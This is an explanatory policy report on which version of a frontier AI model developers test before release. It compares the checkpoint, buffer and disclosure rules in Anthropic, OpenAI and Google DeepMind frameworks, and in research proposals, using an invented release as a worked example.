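# Requirements to test a frontier AI model's final weights in company frameworks, the EU Code of Practice and US state laws

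## Which version of a model gets tested, and why it matters

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Before releasing one, developers usually run capability evaluations, which test whether the model can do something dangerous, such as help make a biological weapon or break into a well-protected computer network. These evaluations can take weeks, and training often continues while they run, so the released model may differ from the one the testers examined.

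Several kinds of rule are now relevant to that gap. Many developers have published a frontier safety framework, a policy on how the company will test for severe risks and respond to what it finds. The European Union has a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. California and other US states have passed laws on frontier models. A rule's requirements can depend on a single word, such as "final", "release" or even "model", and these words are hard to interpret without knowing how developers make models.

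### From the first training run to release

A language model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that are set during training and determine how the model behaves. In pretraining, the first and largest training run, the developer adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next in an enormous body of text. Most of the model's knowledge comes from this stage. But a model fresh from pretraining is awkward to use and to test, because it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of testing practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large developers, notes that a benchmark may reveal little about an early-stage model before fine-tuning.

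Post-training covers everything after that first run. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, each attempt is scored, and training adjusts the weights to favour what scored well. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) lists both methods, with reward signals from people and from machines. Post-training can make a model much better at, for example, coding or long chains of reasoning.

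Safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, is also part of post-training, and it doesn't have to come last. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports that the company mixed demonstrations of correct refusals with training on ordinary tasks and tool use. There may be no stage at which a model trained this way has all its abilities but hasn't learned to refuse any harmful requests.

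Finally, the developer chooses one or more release candidates and fixes faults that testers have reported. It writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation, and may add classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. Both are separate from the weights, and the developer can change either one without any training.

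Throughout this process the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at different points in training. (Anthropic, the developer of Claude, calls them snapshots.) A near-final checkpoint is one the developer saves late in training, when it expects only small further changes, though that expectation can be wrong. xAI ran all the evaluations it reported for Grok 4 Fast on what it called a "near-final release checkpoint". The final weights are the exact weights that users get at release.

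A model's release can happen in stages. Anthropic gave its own staff access to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before it published the model's system card, the document that describes a model's tests and risks. Because the model looked unusually capable, the company first spent 24 hours reviewing whether it might damage internal systems. Models can also change after release. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026, and fifteen days later it published a separate system card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), for an October update of both.

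### Versions that exist only for testing

A model that refuses to answer a question about growing a virus scores zero on it, even if it could have answered correctly. Developers therefore often measure a model's abilities by testing a helpful-only version, which they have trained to comply with requests.

If a developer trains a model's abilities and refusals together, no earlier checkpoint has the same abilities without the refusals. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, point out that the developer must then build a helpful-only version for the tests. They also found that labels for the tested versions are unreliable. For example, Meta described some of its cybersecurity tests as running "without guardrails", but the models in them kept refusing.

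Helpful-only versions complicate any simple demand to "test the final weights". Such a version has different weights from the released model almost by definition, but testing it may give a better measure of what a thief or a determined attacker could get out of that model. Tests of the released version measure how well its safeguards hold. Bowen and colleagues argue that these tests can only set a lower bound on the harm an attacker might do, because people keep finding new jailbreaks (ways of talking a model out of its refusals). They want companies to report both kinds of result. A sensible rule on versions would also have to cover both and specify how closely the helpful-only version must match the released model.

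### One name, several versions

Model names don't show most of these differences between versions. In August 2026 OpenAI released new versions of its GPT-5.6 models while older ones stayed in use in Codex, its coding product, and elsewhere. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* labels the versions "July" and "August" because they share a name. A product can also use an early version of a model. The web research tool described in OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) ran on an early version of o3 that OpenAI had optimized for browsing.

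The opposite happens too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two products with identical weights. Fable has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone; Mythos has looser ones and goes to vetted users. Anthropic kept the arrangement for their successors in November, as it explained in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A rule about weights would treat such a pair as one thing to test, and a rule about products would treat it as two. (The EU Code has its own definition of "model".)

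So "tested Grok 4.20" can refer to different versions of the model. xAI reported results for the final deployed checkpoint unless it said otherwise, but the outside evaluators who tested the model's refusals had an early snapshot. Anthropic likewise reported results for the final snapshots of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 "unless otherwise specified", and it gave outside testers different iterations, some with harmlessness training and some without. Some outside observers now track which version was tested. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of an index of company safety practice, records that the final rounds of safety evaluations for GPT-5 used the same version that OpenAI released.

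A version mismatch is a difference between the version of a model that was tested and the version that was released. Mismatches are common, and many are probably harmless, but the model's name doesn't show which ones are harmless.

### What can change after a test

A model's abilities can change during post-training, which is partly meant to improve them. Since 2024, people have disputed how much abilities change in the last few weeks before release, and whether that change justifies delaying the release to test the final weights.

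A model's refusal rate can change quickly between versions. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, received OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, 22 days before its public release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test of whether the model would help someone get around the screening that DNA-synthesis companies apply to orders. With the biological classifiers switched off, the first variant refused 2.1% of requests. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. Variants with full production safeguards had blocked every such request from the start, so the low refusal rate would not have affected ordinary users. But if the first variant had been released, anyone who got past the classifiers would have met almost no refusals.

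The model's virology ability hardly changed over the same weeks. Four pre-release variants scored between about 59% and 62% on a virology test where the expert baseline is 21.6%, counting only the questions that the model answered. Testing only the first variant would therefore have given an accurate picture of the model's virology ability but a badly wrong one of its refusals. SecureBio described all the variants as having the same underlying checkpoint, which suggests that a matching checkpoint does not guarantee matching behaviour.

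A model that can search the web and run programs can do things that the same weights cannot do alone, so a developer that adds a tool after testing changes what the model can do without changing the weights. When OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" in cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework, it described what the model could do "with the right tools and access". System prompts also affect how a model behaves. Anthropic found that safety instructions in the system prompt on its website made Mythos 5.1 handle harmful requests better.

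The amount of computation a model uses when answering is easier to overlook. Many current models can reason at length before they answer, and users or products choose how much. OpenAI ran its safety evaluations of the August GPT-5.6 models at the lowest reasoning settings in deployment, saying that these account for the vast majority of use. This is reasonable for estimating everyday behaviour, but it gives less assurance about how the models behave at higher settings, even though the weights are the same.

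### An invented release

The following release is hypothetical but realistic. A developer is post-training a new model and wants to know whether it could help with biological weapons.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer saves checkpoint A and starts capability evaluations on it. |
| 28 | The evaluations end after 20 business days. A has scored 61% on a hazardous biology test whose alarm level is 70%. |
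| 35 | Post-training, which has continued all along, yields version B. |
| 35 to 42 | The developer runs refusal tests on B and no others. |
| 42 | The developer releases B. |
| Three months later | More post-training yields version C. |

The alarm level stands in for a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards. A scored nine points below the alarm level. The developer may treat that gap as a safety margin, which some frameworks call a buffer, in case the model is or becomes more capable than its tests showed. Whether nine points is enough depends on how five weeks of post-training changed the model's ability in biology, and nobody has measured that. B might score 60% or 72%. The refusal tests can't show which, because a model can refuse reliably and still know more than its predecessor.

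Repeating the full evaluations on B would take until day 63 and delay the release by three weeks. It is also unclear whether A counts as a "near-final checkpoint". That depends on how much change the developer expected after day 0.

### Questions for any rule on testing

Applied to this release, rules on testing can differ in at least five respects.

- Which version must the developer test? "The model" might mean A, B, a helpful-only relative of either, or the whole family. Anthropic based its decision on Mythos Preview both on release candidates and on trends across earlier snapshots, so a rule need not pick a single version.

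- By when? "Before release" is the obvious deadline, but some dangers arrive earlier. The Frontier Model Forum observes that a model able to act on its own could cause harm inside the company, and that someone could steal the weights during training. It also describes developers who put precautionary safeguards in place and finish detailed assessments in parallel with a limited release. For the invented developer, a deadline at first internal use could fall before day 42, perhaps before B exists.

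- What change requires a new test? The step from A to B is one candidate and the step from B to C another. A rule could count added training computation, set a fixed interval, or look for signs of a jump in ability. It could also leave the matter to the developer's judgment. According to the Frontier Model Forum, models that show only incremental improvement often get lighter assessments: mostly automated benchmarks that take days, where a fuller assessment near a threshold can take up to a couple of weeks or longer. That saves effort when the improvement really is incremental, which is the very thing in doubt.

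- What must the developer disclose about a mismatch, and to whom? The natural place is the model report, a term that covers system cards, the EU's Safety and Security Model Reports and the transparency reports of US state laws. Some of these go to the public and some to a regulator. The invented developer could publish "61%, below our alarm level" under the released model's name. The figure would be accurate for A, and a reader would have no way of knowing that B never took the test.

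- Is the rule binding? Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, voluntary. It keeps a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to set out how it meets legal obligations such as California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. If the invented developer had promised to test final weights only in a voluntary policy, releasing B on day 42 would break its word. Had a statute with penalties required the test, the same release could cost it a fine.

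## 2023 to early 2025: company rules based on training compute and deployment

The first rules on when to test a frontier model were voluntary, and the companies wrote them for themselves. In May 2024 sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published detailed policies before then, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). (METR is a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models.)

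All three policies tied testing mainly to the growth of training. After testing a model, a developer would test it again once its training had grown by a set amount, regardless of when the model was released. By April 2025, Anthropic had loosened its schedule and OpenAI had replaced its own with a rule based on deployments.

### Tests at set intervals

Raw computation is a poor measure of how far training has come, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips. The three companies therefore used effective compute, which adjusts for this. Version 1.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) defined it as roughly the computation a model would have needed without improvements in training techniques. If a new technique makes training twice as efficient, a run with the same number of operations has twice the effective compute. Effective compute cannot be measured directly,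 so Anthropic planned to estimate it from the model's performance, such as how well the model predicted text in a test set.

Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September 2023. During training and fine-tuning, the company would test for dangerous abilities "after every 4x jump in effective compute", including in the middle of a run, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools. It would set the tests' alarm level slightly below the dangerous level, aiming for a buffer of 6x in effective compute. If a model reached the alarm level before the next level of safeguards was ready, Anthropic would pause training. If the model had already passed the dangerous level, the company would lock down access to the weights and consider deleting them.

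Anthropic included the buffer because it expected to overshoot sometimes. Serious tests take a long time and probably require fine-tuning the model first. A half-trained model may also lack abilities that later fine-tuning would bring out, so testing it can underestimate what the finished model can do. Anthropic promised to do some fine-tuning before such tests and relied on the buffer to cover any remaining underestimate.

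Anthropic's policy required the stricter safeguards of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) if a model was dangerous "at any stage in its training", not only in its final weights. For example, a model might be dangerous after pretraining but before it had learned to refuse. The safeguards also applied if post-training worth less than 1% of the total training cost could make the model dangerous. Anthropic reasoned that a thief could almost certainly remove the model's refusals for less than that. To test the safeguards, the policy required experts to attack an ASL-3 model as it would be released, with refusal training and misuse detection in place. Anthropic could deploy the model only if they failed to get seriously dangerous help from it.

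Three months later, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set a shorter interval as part of a broader commitment to test "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change", before, during and after training. OpenAI would test every time effective compute had more than doubled, and after any major algorithmic breakthrough. It would run the same evaluations on "pre-mitigation" versions, which were base models and models fine-tuned for a particular misuse, with no safety measures, and on "post-mitigation" versions, which had those measures in place. Each kind got a risk score from low to critical, and OpenAI could deploy a model only if its post-mitigation score was medium or below.

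OpenAI gave no buffer size. Forecasts partly served the same purpose, because the restrictions on deployment and further development applied to models that the company expected to reach a risk level as well as to models that had already reached it. But a forecast's reliability depends on the people making it, and outsiders can't check it against a number in the policy.

Google DeepMind was the last to publish its policy and chose the widest interval. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) presented the policy on 17 May 2024. The wording of the *Frontier Safety Framework* itself is tentative: "We are aiming to evaluate our models every 6x in effective compute", and for every three months of fine-tuning progress. The company would design "early warning evaluations" to be triggered before a model came within 6x effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning,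 of a Critical Capability Level (its term for a capability threshold), so the buffer was at least as large as the interval.

Google DeepMind described this framework as exploratory and hoped to implement it by early 2025. It adopted version 2.0 on 4 February 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025), so the original intervals may have applied to very little testing.

### What the buffer has to cover

If a developer last tested a model at effective compute *C* and tests are due at every fourfold increase, the next test is due at 4*C*. A model released just before that point has had almost 3*C* of training since its last test, which is nearly three quarters of its total training. The share is nearly half with a twofold interval and nearly five sixths with a sixfold interval.

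The buffer has to make that untested stretch safe. Suppose a dangerous ability appears at effective compute *T*. With a buffer of size *b*, the alarm goes off at *T*/*b*, so a clean result at *C* means that *C* is below *T*/*b*. If tests are a factor of *k* apart in effective compute, the model can grow to *kC* before the next one, which is below (*k*/*b*) × *T*. The model therefore can't reach *T* between tests if *b* is at least *k*.

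With Anthropic's numbers, *k* = 4 and *b* = 6, the model can reach at most two thirds of *T* by the time the next test starts. The remaining factor, 6/4 = 1.5, allows for continued training during the tests, which is the reason Anthropic gave for making the buffer larger than the interval.

| Framework | Interval in effective compute | Most training possible after the last test | Buffer | Room to train while the next tests run |
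|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4x | 75% | 6x | 1.5x |
| OpenAI, 2023 | 2x | 50% | No figure | Unknown |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6x | 83% | At least 6x | Possibly none |

The 6x minimum buffer that Google DeepMind promised doesn't allow for training during tests. In the worst case, the model reaches the threshold just as the next round of tests begins, and any training during those tests pushes it past the threshold. To prevent this, the company would have had to pause training during the tests or use a buffer larger than 6x.

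How long a factor of 1.5 lasts depends on how fast effective compute grows. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, estimates that it grew about 35x a year for the most capable models between 2018 and 2024. That figure is the product of 4.2x a year from more computation, 2.8x from better algorithms, and an informal guess of 3x from post-training. At 35x a year, a fourfold increase takes a little under five months, a sixfold increase takes six months, and a factor of 1.5 takes about six weeks, which would be enough for the four weeks of evaluations in the invented release.

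But that is an average across successive models from the whole industry, and a single training run can move much faster. For example, a 100-day run might add effective compute at a constant rate and end with ten times as much as the last model tested. The new model would match the old one on day 10. A fourfold test would be due on day 40 and the sixfold buffer would run out on day 60, leaving 20 days for testing. If testing took 28 days, the results would arrive on day 68, when the model would have 6.8 times the effective compute of the last one known to be safe. To avoid this, the developer would have to pause training on day 60 or start testing earlier.

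Suppose the day-40 test finds nothing concerning. The next fourfold test would fall on day 160, but the run ends on day 100. The developer could then release a model with 2.5 times the effective compute of the tested checkpoint, and the compute rule would not require another test. Under the reasoning behind the buffer, a difference between the tested and released versions is harmless if it is small compared with the buffer, and 2.5 is well below 6.

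Tests produce scores, so the developer has to work out how many points correspond to a factor of six in effective compute. Take the hazardous biology test from the invented release and suppose, generously, that every doubling of effective compute adds ten points. A factor of six is about 2.6 doublings, or 26 points. If a model becomes dangerous at 70%, the alarm should be at 44%, and the model would have set it off well before checkpoint A, which scored 61%. If 70% is already the alarm, with the buffer built in, then A is comfortably safe. The same score supports opposite decisions, depending on a relationship between scores and compute that nobody knew well in 2023. Post-training makes this harder because it can improve a particular skill considerably with little extra compute.

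### A buffer or a final test

Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who tracks AI companies' safety practices, commented on this difference in 2024, after reports that OpenAI had rushed its tests of GPT-4o. He thought a lack of time to test the final model wasn't necessarily a serious problem, because a company could skip that test if it had tested a recent version and its tests had a large enough buffer. He read Anthropic's policy as relying on the buffer between evaluations for safety, without requiring a test of the final model. OpenAI's safety plan, as he read its framework, depended on testing the final model before deployment, so rushing that test undermined the plan.

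He later added a correction that OpenAI had explicitly committed to testing at every doubling of effective compute, but had perhaps only strongly suggested that it would test every final model. He based this on two sentences from OpenAI. One allowed it to deploy only models with a post-mitigation score of medium or below. The other, from OpenAI's summary of the framework, said the company would "evaluate all our frontier models, including at every 2x effective compute increase". thezvi also quoted this sentence in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. He noted that the ambiguity hardly mattered for GPT-4o, because OpenAI claimed to have evaluated GPT-4o itself, not an earlier version.

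The correction seems right, though the framework is closer to his first reading. A post-mitigation score requires a version with its safety measures in place, usually a late one. In one of OpenAI's example scenarios, staff keep evaluating a model "through the rest of the development process" before the company approves its deployment. But the framework doesn't commit OpenAI to testing the exact weights it releases. The closest commitment is to test "after training", which could mean after pretraining.

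Stein-Perlman's reading of Anthropic's policy is easier to confirm. Version 1.0 sets intervals for capability evaluations in both compute and calendar time, and neither interval depends on release.

People who discussed the point with him disagreed about whether a buffer is good enough. One agreed with him in theory but still wanted tests of the final model, because they show its abilities directly and require simpler reasoning to interpret. They also discussed whether unhurried tests on a model 90% of the way through training would be better than hurried tests on the final model. One participant thought it depended on which 10% was missing. He or she expected two versions with the same post-training but slightly different amounts of pretraining to be very similar, but thought the last 30% of post-training might make a significant difference. This is a problem for interval rules, because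 the final weeks before a release are mostly post-training, where effective compute is least informative.

### Anthropic drops the fixed buffer

On 15 October 2024 Anthropic moved to a two-step process. In version 2.0 of its policy, Anthropic committed to preliminary assessments of new and existing models, "as needed", to find out whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through a comprehensive assessment. Either of two conditions was enough:

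- Automated tests in risk-relevant areas showed an improvement equivalent to 4x or more in effective compute.
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities had accumulated.

The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could also order a comprehensive assessment at any time. For every other model, "no further testing is necessary".

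That last clause settles the question that Stein-Perlman had answered by inference. Under version 2.0, Anthropic could release a model that had never had a comprehensive assessment if it wasn't much more capable than one that had. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), from March, and version 2.2, from May, have the same clause and triggers. The clause and triggers applied until 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect.

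Each model was always compared with the last one that had gone through a comprehensive assessment, so small increases added up. Three updates of 1.6x each multiply to about 4.1x, so the third would trigger a new assessment even though no single update came close to the threshold. This is sensible, because a rule that compared each release only with the one before it could let a model change a lot over several releases without being tested.

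A comprehensive assessment was more demanding than the tests in version 1.0. Anthropic had to make the case that a model was unlikely to reach a capability threshold "absent surprising advances" in widely accessible post-training methods. It had to map the likely routes to harm, test a version of the model without the safety training that could hide its abilities, and try as hard as a realistic attacker would to draw out those abilities. It also had to forecast how much the results would improve with further training before the next comprehensive assessment. The company hoped to finish within about a month after a model became notably more capable. If it couldn't make the case, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

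Anthropic dropped the 6x buffer, explaining in its changelog that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict the precise buffer required with confidence. It replaced the number with the informal forecasts and some headroom in case somebody stole the model, or modified it through one of Anthropic's own fine-tuning products, in the months after testing. If a model was only just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer "may choose" to limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase. Anthropic also lengthened the calendar interval from three months to six because, it said, the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often instead of testing thoroughly and improving their methods.

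Both reasons are believable. A 6x buffer that nobody can translate into test scores is falsely precise, and four hurried rounds of testing a year may well be worse than two careful ones. But both changes loosened the policy on post-training. The policy now allowed more post-training to go untested and no longer kept a fixed buffer to cover it. If post-training multiplies effective compute by 3 a year, as Anthropic guessed, three months of it multiplies effective compute by 1.3 and six months by 1.7.

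Anthropic had also narrowed its definition of effective compute, which it now planned to track during pretraining. It said it had no metric for estimating the gains from fine-tuning and similar methods more precisely, so it counted them in months. Five weeks of reinforcement learning would count as five weeks even if it transformed the model. The automated tests in the preliminary assessment might still reveal the change if Anthropic ran them on the new version.

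### OpenAI ties tests to deployment

OpenAI replaced its beta framework with Version 2 on 15 April 2025. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI explained that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, "sometimes without major new training runs". This undermines a rule based on training compute, since a model could become much more capable without doubling its total training compute. Version 2 has no compute interval, and testing depends on what OpenAI is about to deploy.

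The closest term to "final weights" is "deployment candidate model", from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework's evaluations are meant to approximate the full capability that an adversary could extract from that model. OpenAI would use the highest-capability settings, the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks) and a version that almost never refuses, which "may require a separate model variant".

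OpenAI can draw its conclusion about the "deployment candidate model" from tests on a helpful-only version, but it doesn't define that term or state how closely the two models must match. If engineers build the helpful-only version from a month-old checkpoint, whether the results still "approximate" the candidate is a matter of judgment.

Version 2 applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold whose risks an existing Safeguards Report doesn't address. (A Safeguards Report is OpenAI's internal account of its protections and how well they work.) OpenAI lists four examples of covered deployments:

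- every frontier model that it plans to deploy externally;
- any agentic system, meaning one that acts with some independence, that substantially extends what such systems can do, including important ones deployed only inside the company;
- any significant change in how it deploys an existing model, such as releasing the weights, allowing fine-tuning or adding significant new features, if the existing reports don't really fit the model after the change;
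- incremental updates and distilled models whose capability has risen unexpectedly far.

The third example fills a gap in the compute rules, since adding tools or releasing the weights leaves effective compute unchanged.

The fourth is harder to apply. It covers an update only after someone notices that the update is unexpectedly capable, and the obvious way to find out is to run the tests that coverage would require. Ordinary product benchmarks might give a hint, but they won't necessarily show a gain in virology. OpenAI gives its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, the final say in ambiguous cases.

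Under a separate clause, if forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk during development, before external deployment, OpenAI "will select an appropriate checkpoint during development" for the framework to cover. The clause is meant to catch danger inside the company before release, so this test is in addition to testing the release candidate. But OpenAI chooses the checkpoint, and the duty depends on its own forecast.

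Before deployment, every covered model "undergoes the suite of Scalable Evaluations", which are automated tests with preset scores that indicate a model may have reached a threshold. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group can decide that the model has crossed a threshold, that it hasn't, or that it needs a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or red-teaming by human experts. Only the automated suite is compulsory, which makes it much more practical to test a late version, because automated tests are far quicker to repeat on new weights than a laboratory study.

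A footnote relaxes the rules for a model's descendants, which are models that OpenAI makes from it by distillation (training another model to imitate it), fine-tuning or quantization (storing the weights less precisely so that the model runs more cheaply). If the original model didn't reach the High threshold, the lower of OpenAI's two levels, its descendants "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. It's unclear whether "safety measures" includes tests. The footnote is attached to the example about incremental updates, which suggests that it does, but elsewhere in the framework OpenAI mostly uses "measures" and "safeguards" for protections. Either way, the exemption doesn't cover descendants of a model that has already reached High.

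In Version 2, OpenAI also promised that for major deployments it would publish "the scope of testing performed", its capability evaluations in each category and its reasons for deploying, with redactions where necessary. A full description of the scope ought to include which version of the model the testers had, but OpenAI didn't explicitly commit to naming that version or explaining how it differed from the released one.

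### Versions A, B and C under these rules

In the invented release, the developer tests checkpoint A from day 0 to day 28, releases version B on day 42 after testing only its refusals, and finishes version C three months later, around day 130. In this example, post-training also adds 20% to effective compute between A and B and another 20% between B and C, so C has 1.44 times the effective compute of A. The 70% alarm level is assumed to include any required buffer.

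| Rule | Capability tests on B before release? | Capability tests on C before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 | No | Not on C itself, but a three-month test is due around day 90 |
| OpenAI, beta | Probably | Probably, if the change in capability is more than trivial |
| Google DeepMind, version 1.0 | No | As for Anthropic's version 1.0, but only as an aim |
| Anthropic, versions 2.0 to 2.2 | No, unless a preliminary assessment shows a large jump | No, with the same exception |
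| OpenAI, version 2 | Yes, on the most natural reading | Depends on whether C counts as a new frontier model or an update |

Anthropic's first policy would have allowed the developer to release B. Even if B would have scored 72%, above the alarm threshold, the sixfold buffer should still have kept it far from danger. But the developer wouldn't have known that the threshold had been crossed until around day 90, seven weeks after B's release. The day-90 tests might have used B or an unfinished version of C. If C came out on day 130, it would again have had nearly six weeks of training since the last tests.

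Under the beta framework, the refusal tests on B would not have been enough. OpenAI had promised to run the same evaluations before and after adding safety measures, so a test of A would provide only one of the two results needed, unless A already had the safety measures that B was to ship with. In that case the developer could argue that A's score carried over to B, and whether the framework allowed this would depend on how the ambiguity that Stein-Perlman noticed was resolved.

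The later versions of Anthropic's policy are the most permissive in this case. A has just had a comprehensive assessment, increases of 1.2x and 1.44x are far below 4x, and day 130 is well short of six months. If the developer thought B needed a preliminary assessment, automated tests might reveal a sudden gain. Otherwise, it could release both B and C based on A's results. If B would in fact have scored 72%, the developer would have no fixed buffer, only its forecast from day 28 of how much further training would raise the score.

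OpenAI's version 2 sets the strictest requirement for B. B is a frontier model that the developer plans to deploy externally, so it must go through the automated suite first. If the suite takes only a few days, the developer could run it between day 35 and day 42 and use the longer studies of A as supporting evidence. The developer could argue that A and B are the same "model", which went through the suite on day 0. OpenAI's wording doesn't rule this out, but "deployment candidate" fits B, the version about to be deployed, much better than A, a checkpoint that the developer has since trained for five more weeks.

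Whether C needs the tests depends largely on whether the developer calls it a new frontier model, which must be tested, or an incremental update to a model below the High threshold. An incremental update ordinarily doesn't need the tests unless someone has reason to suspect a significant increase in capability. Because C has 20% more effective compute and a modest product announcement, probably nobody would have reason to suspect one.

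None of these policies would clearly have stopped the developer from publishing A's 61% as B's result. In 2023 Anthropic promised to share evaluation results after deployment "where possible", and from 2024 it promised summaries of its capability reports when it deployed a model. OpenAI's promise to publish the scope of testing is the most useful to an outside reader, though a developer could keep it without naming the version tested.

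## 2024 to 2025: proposals to test final weights or disclose the difference

OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in December 2024. According to the system card, the company used a near-final checkpoint for red teaming and its Preparedness Framework tests, and a later release version for other tests. OpenAI argued that the earlier results still applied.

Over the following year, researchers and an industry body proposed what developers should test and report. None of the proposals required every test to be run on the final weights. Some would accept results from an earlier checkpoint under certain conditions, and others asked only that the developer disclose how the tested model differed from the final one.

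### What the proposals ask for

The closest thing to a final-weights rule came from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body. In April 2025 it listed good practices for testing whether a model can overcome the obstacles that now keep people from causing severe harm. One was to test either the release version or a model "very similar" to it, with the important fine-tuning already done. This wording would allow developers to test a near-final checkpoint. The Forum added that some developers were exploring how to make this safer by using automated measurements to confirm that changes made after the tested checkpoint stayed within acceptable bounds. It called these techniques "not yet reliable" and said that developers were therefore conservative in estimating how much abilities might change between late checkpoints.

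The Forum was describing its members' practice more than making demands of them. Its statement is still useful as an admission, because these companies have the most to gain from reusing old results, and their own industry body said they couldn't yet reliably check whether doing so was safe.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities. One of its 28 criteria, each worth zero, half a point or one point, concerns model versions. To earn half a point, a developer must state which versions were tested on each benchmark, whether any was identical to the deployed version, and whether the deployed safeguards were in place. If only earlier or alternative versions were tested, a full point also requires "some estimate of its capability difference" from the deployed model.

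McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge no established way to make this estimate, so they accept whatever method seems most reasonable to the evaluator. A developer could run both versions on a benchmark that is still hard enough to show a difference between them, or describe how the versions' training differed and what effect that might have had. Even a brief description in words is acceptable. The standard covers only disclosure, so a developer can earn full marks even if its test was badly designed or used the wrong version, as long as readers can tell that from what it discloses.

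METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template that developers can copy and adapt. METR based it mainly on the EU Code of Practice and warns that it doesn't necessarily represent METR's view of an ideal framework. It went through three editions in 2025.

Despite their headings, two entries in METR's April edition do not address which checkpoint to test. Under "Reassessment for material changes", METR lists changes around the model, such as new patterns of use or new systems that build on it. Under "Representative model evaluations", it asks for tests with realistic tools and inputs.

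That edition lists milestones at which developers could assess a model during development, and METR advised them to select one or two. The list includes the end of each fine-tuning phase, but METR recommended two other milestones, every doubling of effective compute and the point before the model starts running significant operations inside the company. It separately called for automated benchmarks after each significant training phase, with an alert for unexpected gains. It also let developers skip some or all of the process for a model they had made by "minor modifications" to an assessed one, if the reasons for accepting the original clearly applied to the new model.

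By August METR had settled on two levels of testing. A developer would run lighter, possibly automated tests at trigger points such as the end of each post-training phase. It would run the full assessment at least before release, and again whenever the model's capabilities changed materially, which the lighter tests might reveal. The November edition of the template keeps this arrangement and adds a full reassessment at least every six months for a developer's most capable released models, with some exceptions.

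Under the template, the developer in the invented release would probably assess checkpoint A fully, run a lighter test on version B after day 35, and assess B fully only if the lighter test showed a material change. That is a sensible way to use a near-final checkpoint, but the list of trigger points ends in "and/or", so a developer could adopt the template and leave out the test after post-training.

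Bowen and colleagues want companies to report results both with and without safeguards. They don't mention checkpoints directly, but their definitions narrow the choice of which to test. The version with safeguards is typically the one that users get. The version without them should have "similar or greater capabilities" on uncontroversial subjects, where neither version refuses. Comparing the two on those subjects gives developers a practical way to check whether a helpful-only version is a fair stand-in for the released model, which OpenAI's 2025 framework left to judgment.

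*Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a list of recommendations, advises developers to offer outside evaluators access before deployment to at least a helpful-only version of the model, with no safeguards running while it answers. It also advises developers to let the evaluators publish what they find.

| Proposal | Version to test | What to do about a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | The release version or one very similar to it | Be conservative about how much abilities may have changed |
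| METR, August edition | Not specified for the full assessment; lighter tests may follow each post-training phase | Repeat the full assessment if abilities change materially |
| McCaslin and colleagues | Any | Disclose it and, for full marks, estimate the difference |
| Bowen and colleagues | One with safeguards and one without | No separate rule, but the version without safeguards should be about as capable as the other or more so |

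### The case for testing the final weights

Testing the final weights evaluates the model that users will get. It also means the developer does not have to judge whether the changes since the last test were minor. Company staff usually make that judgment shortly before a launch, when they have a strong incentive to find the changes minor.

McCaslin and colleagues note that earlier checkpoints are often less capable than the deployed model. If so, tests of an older version probably understate the deployed model's capabilities more often than they overstate them, and understating them is the dangerous error.

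Testing the released version also makes results easier for outsiders to check, because anyone with access to that version can repeat the developer's tests. McCaslin and colleagues point out that even a very detailed report may not let others replicate a result if the developer tested a private version of the model.

The strongest argument comes from how developers use the results together.

Bowen and colleagues distinguish four cases, based on whether a model has dangerous abilities without safeguards and whether it refuses reliably with them. If a model has no dangerous abilities and refuses reliably, they consider it likely to be safe even if its weights are released. If it has dangerous abilities but refuses reliably, they would allow restricted access through the developer's own servers and would want strong protection against theft of the weights.

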